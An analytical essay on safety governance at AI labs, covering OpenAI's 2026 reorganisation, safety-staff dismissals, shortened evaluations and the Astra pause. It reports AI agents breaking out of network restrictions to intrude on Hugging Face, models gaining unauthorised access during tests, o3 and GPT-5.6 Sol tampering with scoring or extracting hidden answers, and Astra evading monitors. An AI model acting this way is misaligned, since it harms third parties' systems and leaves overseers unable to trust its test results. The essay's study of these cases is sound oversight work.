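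OpenAI's worst known incident partly supports the argument. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing got around their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Safety specialists working beside those engineers might have understood it sooner. But if the account of the spring change is right, safety and research already reported to the same executive during those months, so a shared executive doesn't ensure that an engineer's odd observation reaches the right specialist.

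The drawback of merging safety and research under one executive appears when the two groups disagree. If they have separate heads, a safety lead who loses an argument can take it to the chief executive, who then hears both sides. An executive who runs both groups decides alone whether a danger justifies a delay, and the chief executive may hear only the conclusion. Glaese came from alignment and may give safety a great deal of weight, but her successor might not.

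Suppose a separate safety team finds half of all serious problems and takes every one to the chief executive, while an integrated team finds 80% because it is closer to the work. The merger is then an improvement if the shared boss fixes or passes on more than 62.5% of the problems her staff bring her. That threshold seems easy to meet in an ordinary month, but harder in the week before a major launch, when every problem threatens the launch date.

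A company could get most of the benefit without the drawback if safety staff worked inside the research teams but someone outside research decided their pay, promotion and dismissal. Rosenbacke and colleagues set a similar condition, that the pay and promotion of the person who challenges a decision should not depend on that decision going ahead. OpenAI's July reorganisation put the interim head of safety systems under an executive who is also responsible for research.

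### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the summary in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for the evaluator METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. METR published a detailed report in late August. Jasmine Wang, the third, was a programme manager on the safety team.

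OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October, the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company referred to a pattern of misconduct involving several violations but did not describe any of them.

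The three gave different accounts of what the company had told them, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard walked him out.
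- **Wang** said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.
- **Balesni** believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring.

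On 8 October, the dismissed researchers published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied giving The Information its story about the difficulty of monitoring Astra, or any impropriety with METR. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end METR's work or narrow its access, and said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

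The evidence is consistent with retaliation but doesn't show that it happened. The dismissals came about a month after METR's report, and Korbak's account of the reason also fits retaliation. But the same facts fit a real breach of the rules, because someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still share something without permission. Balesni took care to remove sensitive details, but he and the company may have disagreed about which details were sensitive. Wang's case, as she describes it, had nothing to do with METR. OpenAI may have had separate grounds for each dismissal, or it may have decided to dismiss all three and then looked for grounds.

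Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which of these possibilities is correct. They don't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, which rules covered it, who ran the investigation, or whether OpenAI has dismissed people outside the safety teams for similar conduct. The last would be especially useful to know, because if a product manager who kept access to an executive's email for too long would have received a warning, Wang's dismissal needs another explanation. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the matter as a dispute.

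OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details about former employees, but it could still let someone independent read the file. The Safety and Security Committee is an obvious candidate because it can demand reports from leadership and was one of the bodies the three wrote to. The Safety Advisory Group would be less suitable because leadership appoints its members.

The dismissals can discourage dissent even if OpenAI was entirely right. Staff who don't know exactly which rule their colleagues broke can't simply avoid breaking it. If they know only that three people on the safety side lost their jobs, and that one of them blames his conversations with an auditor, they may avoid talking to auditors at all. In his 2024 farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. That was probably good advice, but OpenAI's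 silence about the details of the dismissals makes it harder for an employee in a similar job to follow.

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI also had leverage over former employees. Its staff received much of their pay as equity that vested, or became theirs, over time. People who leave a company usually give up only the equity that has not yet vested, but OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company or reveal its secrets if they wanted to keep their vested equity. That equity was often most of what they had earned there, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, and the practice went back to at least 2019.

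The agreements' secrecy made it hard for former employees who signed to warn colleagues about the terms they would face when they left. The agreements became public because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist. Her story appeared just after Jan Leike's public resignation.

OpenAI gave way within days. In a notice to former employees later that month, it wrote that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, and it released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, the threat may have kept people quiet, so the scarcity of public criticism from those who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were content.

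The withdrawal removed the penalty for criticism after leaving, but not the duty to protect confidential information, which is harder to object to in principle. A former researcher may now say that OpenAI is careless, but to prove it she may need a test result that she has no right to disclose. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, covered the continuing fallout and a letter that called for a way for employees to act if a frontier lab was endangering safety. Only a law could give employees such a mechanism without the company being able to revoke it.

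### What resigning achieves

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. A complaint carries more weight if the person might leave. But those who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its best critics, though some organisations are glad to see them leave.

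Threatening to resign gives a safety lead little direct leverage over leadership. A model may arrive sooner if the person who wants to delay it leaves, whereas losing a researcher who trains models may slow the company down. The safety lead's resignation puts pressure on leadership mainly through other people, such as colleagues who might follow or legislators who might start asking questions.

A public resignation can also harm safety. The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out, when discussing Brundage's careful tone, that open criticism increases the pressure on a company but discourages other safety-minded people from joining it. Little is lost if leadership would never have listened to them, but if it might have, the company could be left with fewer people able to persuade it. The person resigning has to judge whether leadership would listen, and the experience that led them to resign is likely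 to influence that judgement.

David Robinson made his resignation public in an *Atlantic* essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October 2026, two days after news of the dismissals. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, and that this becomes less acceptable as the possible failures grow. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

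Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson describing his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. This makes his criticism harder to dismiss as a personal quarrel, and his work on twelve launches gave him a good view of the process. The criticism is also easier for leadership to accept without changing anything, because a complaint about culture doesn't identify a decision to reverse. OpenAI replied that it already pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

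Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and not in a safety role. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he said the laboratories were racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". In Hirschman's terms, his exit should hurt the company more than a safety researcher's would, because a company in a race needs people who can train models, though one departure is still a small loss for a company of Anthropic's size.

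Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads the team that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he publicly put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His statement was at least as alarming as Robinson's or Coxon's, and he kept his access to Anthropic's models, his staff and his chance to argue with its leaders.

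His example shows that a safety lead at Anthropic could say such things in public and remain in the post. But it is a fairly easy test of that freedom, because Hubinger's warning was not far from the company's own position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing that month that the industry must slow the improvement of frontier models. Publicly opposing the release of a particular Anthropic model in the week of its launch would be a much harder test.

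The clearest example of a company changing a decision after a departure is OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit agreements. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign exposed them, and OpenAI had no other apparent reason to drop a practice it had kept for at least five years. The circumstances were unusually favourable. The documents proved what the company had done, so nobody had to weigh one expert's opinion against another's. Almost every employee had a personal interest in the outcome. OpenAI gave up little by changing course and did not have to delay a product.

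A dispute over a dangerous model has none of these advantages. Outsiders cannot trace any delayed or cancelled release to the resignations. After Leike resigned, OpenAI repeated its promise of computing power but did not show how much it had delivered.

A second possible change is access for outside evaluators. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Altman did the same for OpenAI. This timing is weak evidence that Coxon caused either commitment. Such a commitment probably takes longer than a few days to prepare, and both companies already had a stronger reason to make it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests.

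In their letter, Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked OpenAI to honour its promise to bring outside safety monitors into the company. These monitors would have some of the access that Korbak had, but their jobs would be more secure because they would work for their own organisation. OpenAI could end their access but could not reassign or dismiss them.

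## Time to test: reports of shortened safety evaluations

A safety lead whose job is secure still needs evidence to object to a release, and collecting it takes time. If the launch date is fixed, she may still have all her formal rights at the final meeting but no findings to report. Newspapers have reported that OpenAI rushed its evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025. OpenAI defended its testing in both cases.

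### From a finished model to a decision

Developers organise the work differently, but a thorough evaluation before release goes roughly like this:

1. Staff choose the version to test. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at different stages, and a test result strictly applies only to the checkpoint that produced it.
2. Staff run automated tests, in which software gives the model large sets of questions and tasks and marks the answers.
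3. Experts try to draw out dangerous abilities that the automated tests missed. They may give the model tools, reword a request many times, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on specialised material such as virology papers.
4. Outside organisations apply their own methods. For o3, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, METR measured how long a task the model could complete by itself, Apollo Research looked for deception, and Pattern Labs set it hacking challenges.
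5. Staff add safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, and then try to get past them.
6. Staff retest the model if its training or its safeguards have changed.
7. Reviewers read the results and make a recommendation, and whoever has the final say on the release decides.

A fixed launch date removes work from the middle of this list. Suppose a company plans 20 working days of testing, but training finishes ten days late and the launch date stays where it was. These invented figures show what might happen:

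| Step | Planned days | Days after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 3 | 3 |
| Expert testing | 8 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 4 | 3 |
| Retesting | 3 | 1 |
| Review and decision | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

Total testing time has halved, but the experts' time has fallen by three quarters, from eight days to two, because the automated tests take as long as before. If each day of expert work has a 10% chance of exposing a particular hidden danger, the chance of finding it falls from about 57% to 19%.

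The experts can still object after two days, but probably only on the grounds that they had too little time. Leadership can truthfully reply that the tests found no serious problem.

Testers sometimes acknowledge this limit in their reports. METR found that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, did not outperform the best public models METR had evaluated, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities, meaning that o1-preview might be able to do more than the tests had shown. An executive in a hurry could easily take such a result as permission to go ahead with a release.

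### GPT-4o and the week of tests

OpenAI's leaders had set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the company's first big chance to apply its *Preparedness Framework*. The *Washington Post* reported in July that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new tests in time for the launch, according to three people familiar with the matter. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

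OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before testing began. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because staff expected the model to pass and OpenAI could have cancelled the party.

A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that one week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. Expecting a tight schedule, he had spoken in April to company leaders including Mira Murati, and they had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results.

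The fallback plan was sensible because leadership could act on a bad result without missing the launch date, which made a bad result easier to accept. However, the plan could help only if the team found the problem within the week. The advisory group could still recommend against the release, but it had less time to decide whether to do so.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

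OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) partly supports her. More than 100 outside testers had access to successive versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-4o for more than a week. The single week was for the evaluations under the *Preparedness Framework*, which dealt with catastrophic risks. But the outside testing continued until late June, about six weeks after the public began using the model.

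No public evidence shows that the week of tests missed a danger. The stronger criticism is that leadership chose the launch date first and testers had to fit their work into the time left. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned from OpenAI that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o evaluations, so his criticism must concern earlier products.

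### The Financial Times report on o3

On 11 April 2025, nine months after OpenAI promised more time for testing, the Financial Times reported that testers had less time than before. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cited a person testing o3, who said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology "was less important".

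The comparison with GPT-4 is slightly unfair to OpenAI because GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and its testers had to work out many of their methods during the evaluation. But a person who knew about the evaluation said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months in, which supports the critics. A team with one week would have missed those capabilities unless it could work more than eight times as fast.

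OpenAI said it could work faster because it had automated some of the tests. This explanation is good for known dangers, because once staff have turned a discovery into a set of questions with marked answers, software can run it on every later model. The explanation is weaker for dangers nobody has thought of yet, since someone has to notice a danger before anyone can automate a test for it.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two other complaints from the Financial Times' sources that extra days alone would not have fixed. The first was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing them, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, staff could confirm it with little effort by rerunning the automated tests on the final version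 and repeating the expert work only where the scores had changed.

The other complaint was about fine-tuning. A model that answers questions about viruses badly may do much better after further training on the right material, so testers who skip this step can underestimate what a determined user could get from it. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests of this kind, but according to the report it had run them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini gave results for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biological task but none for the newer models. The company said there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

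Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated *Preparedness Framework*. The framework sets no minimum testing time, so it could not show whether the testers had enough time.

### What METR could examine

According to OpenAI's system card, METR worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days, which is longer than the Financial Times' figure of "days" suggests. In *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*, The Decoder called it a three-week evaluation, which would match if OpenAI was counting working days. The Financial Times' figure therefore doesn't apply to every tester, although it may well apply to the eight people who spoke to the newspaper.

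METR worked on earlier checkpoints of both models. OpenAI gave it some of the company's internal test results and explained the context. That access was enough for METR to find that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of all its attempts at tasks. One task was to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 experiments, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time.

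The finding raised the question of whether o3 might also hide its abilities during a test, which METR could not settle. METR saw no sign of this in the model's outputs, but might not have been able to detect it there. According to OpenAI's summary, METR did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. METR also thought that testing a model only after training could at best provide limited assurance about safety. A longer test of the same kind would have had the same weakness. METR suggested testing models during development and testing directly for hidden abilities.

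### Testing since o3

Some outside testers have since received better access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described its evaluation of GPT-5 as "a big step forward". Using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR's results could be misleading. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams had access to early checkpoints of GPT-5.

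For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. This removed the main objection about o3, that METR had tested a different version from the one OpenAI released. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication because it drew on sensitive information. METR was also less certain of what it had measured, because the model's score depended heavily on which attempts METR counted as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

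In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If so, a testing period that was long enough in 2025 may now be too short.

OpenAI is not the only company with short testing periods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, roughly four times as long.

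In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was reportedly at risk of getting no time to test some new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company would give the institute access to them, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's report includes its findings on the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it.

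*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process in which US officials can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A government review can also give a company's own testers more time, but it focuses mainly on national security, and safety staff can't call for one themselves.

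There is also evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put the launch first. It delayed work on GPT-6 Astra in August, and in September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This suggests that there was enough time to find the model's shortcomings.

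Short testing has therefore continued in part. Outside testers at Anthropic still had a week or less in 2025, and the UK institute's access became less certain in 2026. But METR, which had tested earlier checkpoints of o3, tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether OpenAI's own staff have more or fewer days for testing than they had in April 2025, because the company doesn't routinely publish the figure.

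### Late and missing system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. If the company has to publish it on launch day, staff have a reason to finish the tests first, and outsiders can see which ones they skipped. A company that publishes the card later can launch before the tests are finished. But a late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, since writing up and editing the results also takes time.

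OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, about twelve weeks after the model launched. Futurism noted that both OpenAI and Google drew criticism in 2025 for releasing models without immediately publishing their cards.

xAI went further in July 2025 and released Grok 4 with no system card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Samuel Marks, a researcher at rival Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI and Google at least did some safety assessment before release and documented it, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Without a card, outsiders could not tell what those tests had covered or who had seen the results.

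xAI did produce a report for a later model. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers misuse, loss of control, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that three months later, after a merger with SpaceX, the company launched Grok 4.5 without a card. The article comes from a minor news site, so it is weaker evidence than the coverage of Grok 4. If it is right, xAI's practice has varied from one release to the next.

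OpenAI's recent system cards have been prompt and detailed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day of the launch, and includes work by the UK institute and Apollo Research. The dispute about OpenAI is now over what the cards leave out. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, pointed out that OpenAI had promised in May 2026 to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

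OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. It had rated both models under that framework, which has no separate category for loss of control. The Astra card does report many tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and behaves deceptively. But OpenAI published no overall rating for loss of control that a safety lead could cite against a release, as she could a High or Critical rating in cybersecurity.

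### What the number of days leaves out

The length of a testing period limits what testers can find, but doesn't show how well they used the time. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, outside testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses, using existing benchmarks and basic attempts to mislead the model. They seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that failed. With more time, they can also rule out false alarms, which helps executives who want to release a safe model.

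Their argument assumes that the number of testers stays the same, so that a longer period means more hours of expert work, but in practice the number may change. Ten people provide 50 person-days of work in five days, while two people provide 40 in 20 days. The larger team could easily do a better job in a quarter of the time, especially if it can turn off the model's safeguards, read the model's reasoning and fine-tune it. Two people who can only send questions to the public version may learn little in a month, because they can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or is refusing to.

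Some tasks take days no matter how many people a company assigns, because each step depends on the one before. A tester who sees something odd on Tuesday has to think of an explanation, build a test for it, run the test and check the result, and she probably can't do all that by a Friday deadline. Automation can free her from routine work earlier in the week, but this helps only if the company gives her the hours it saves instead of launching sooner.

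A long testing period can also make the version problem worse. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during 20 business days, so testers may describe a different model from the one the company releases. One solution is to start testing checkpoints early and keep several days at the end for the final version. The team's rehearsals for GPT-4o followed a similar idea, though the final week was still tight.

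Even good safety tests miss some problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. It also describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, and concludes that some harms appear only once people are using a model. More testing time reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, so a safety lead can't guarantee that another two weeks will show whether a model is safe.

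### Two published clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that developers publish two numbers for every new generation of model. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review. An independent body would define the review in advance, and the team would report what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. They avoid calling the second number "time to understand" because understanding, unlike a defined review, may never be complete.

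If a developer finishes a new model every 30 days and a full review takes 40, one review team can check only 9 of the 12 models finished in 360 days. The developer has to hire a second team, slow development, shorten the reviews or release models that nobody has fully checked. Publishing how often it finishes models and how long a full review takes would show outsiders that it faced this choice.

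The proposal doesn't treat any ratio between the numbers as safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a proper review need not be quicker than training, and they accept that a short review can be excellent and a long one inadequate. They worry most about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases its next model before dealing with the uncertainties and incidents left over from the last one. The company would therefore also publish, in advance, a rule stating what it must complete before the next major step, which might include particular evaluations and a review of every serious incident.

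This rule would help a safety lead more than the clocks would. At present, she usually needs a worrying result to make a strong case for delay, and a short testing period makes one less likely. Under the rule, she could object that a listed test was unfinished, without showing that the model was dangerous. Leadership would have to finish the test or break its own published rule by going ahead, and an outside supervisor would publish the override. Anthropic's original policy gave its Responsible Scaling Officer a similar advantage by listing the safeguards that had to be ready.

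A company could manipulate both numbers by starting the building clock late, declaring a review complete too soon or writing the completion rule so narrowly that it omits the difficult questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to keep the clocks, store the raw logs and publish any change in how it counts. Until one exists, the company would time itself and publish its definitions.

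The clocks also measure calendar time, so they have the same weakness as any count of testing days. A company that halved its review team might double its time to check and so appear more careful. It would be better to publish the number of testers and their access alongside the two durations. The start of training is also hard to define when a company makes a new model by training an old one further.

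Any developer could publish the numbers and the rule immediately without revealing how its models work or agreeing to slow down, so publication would not force anyone to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a binding rule needs a contract with outsiders. Without one, leadership could shorten the list of required tests when a launch was running late.

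## The 2026 pause in OpenAI's Astra work

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might have reached Critical, the highest risk level in its *Preparedness Framework*. This is the strongest public case of a developer's own safety rules slowing it down. But OpenAI had started to slow down before it concluded that Astra might have reached Critical, and it has not disclosed whether anyone in leadership wanted to carry on.

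### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

The slowdown began after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Astra played no part in the incident. OpenAI's own publications give the sequence that followed:

- **July:** OpenAI stops running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then lets the work resume piece by piece.
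- **7 August:** OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity, a conclusion it reached the night before. It pauses Astra activities that don't yet meet its new security controls.
- **18 August:** OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remains on hold.
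- **28 August:** OpenAI restarts the large run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI rates Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.
- **3 September:** OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Fortune reported that product work, evaluations and smaller training runs continued in August. OpenAI wrote that the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back probably did little to delay GPT-6 Astra itself.

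OpenAI also said that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. But OpenAI had not published a launch date, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay was a few days or most of a month.

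### What the framework required

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level.

On a strict reading, this means all development of Astra should have stopped. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. It has a reasonable defence, because it had not rated Astra Critical on 7 August. The framework requires extra safeguards during development, but not a halt, for a model that is only forecast to reach that level. A complete halt could also have interrupted work that was making Astra safer. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first.

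Under this defence, a company never has to halt if it waits to rate a model until its new standards are ready. By the time OpenAI gave Astra the rating, it had restarted its largest run and judged the safeguards good enough for release, so the formal rating itself did not stop any work. There is no evidence that OpenAI timed the rating to avoid a halt, and it deserves some credit for acting when a Critical model was only a possibility.

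The halt also ends when OpenAI has specified adequate standards, which it writes itself. OpenAI had not updated the framework in time, so in August staff were still defining the security requirements while training runs were on hold for them. A safety lead who thought the requirements were too weak would have had no earlier text to compare them with.

The decision to release Astra still required considerable judgement. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

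OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring is one of the three safeguards OpenAI relies on, along with alignment and security. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

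OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. US senator Chris Van Hollen had called on the company to reconsider the release and was still waiting for answers on 29 September. He wrote that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing", according to lamplighter's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026), a discussion page on the Drudge Retort.

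### The rules or the incident?

OpenAI has given more than one explanation for the pause. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported. At a briefing that day, Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, said everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems.

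The dates suggest that the incident caused the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, two days before the company reached its finding on Astra. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the start of the halt to July. In the days before the Astra announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

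The framework affected how OpenAI responded to the finding. The company extended its monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools, and paused the Astra work that did not meet the strictest controls. Staff would probably have noticed Astra's hacking ability without a framework, but the Critical threshold gave them a reason to treat it as more than a good test score. OpenAI had also published the threshold in advance, so ignoring it would have been embarrassing.

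Anthropic offers a rough comparison because in February it had given up its unconditional promise to pause. In mid-August, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by early September, Anthropic had revealed that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training amid concerns about rogue agents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Frightening incidents can therefore lead a company to pause even when its rules don't clearly require it. OpenAI's rules may still have made its slowdown longer or broader.

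### Who decided

No public source identifies who made the decision. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause, whether the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed it, or whether Sam Altman needed persuading. Its posts use "we" throughout. The framework gives the chief executive the final say, but that does not establish that he made this decision.

The framework also has a fast track for urgent risks, in which the advisory group processes a report quickly and its chair coordinates with leadership. OpenAI announced its finding within a day of reaching it, which would fit the fast track, but did not mention using that procedure.

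Public statements suggest that leadership agreed with the pause. Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if the models' capabilities outstripped safety work. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that the field should build tools to coordinate this kind of pacing across companies and countries. Executives might have made similar statements after losing an internal argument, but nobody has publicly described one.

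Leadership also had its own reasons to slow down. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have harmed it far more than losing two weeks of training. Its safety staff were in an unusually weak position after the departures and reorganisation of July, so it is unlikely that they forced leadership to pause in August.

The case is therefore decent evidence that the rules mattered, but not that safety staff could have prevailed against leadership. If Altman had wanted to launch Astra on 15 August, he could have overruled the advisory group under the framework, and only the board could have stopped him. The events of August didn't test whether the board would have done so.

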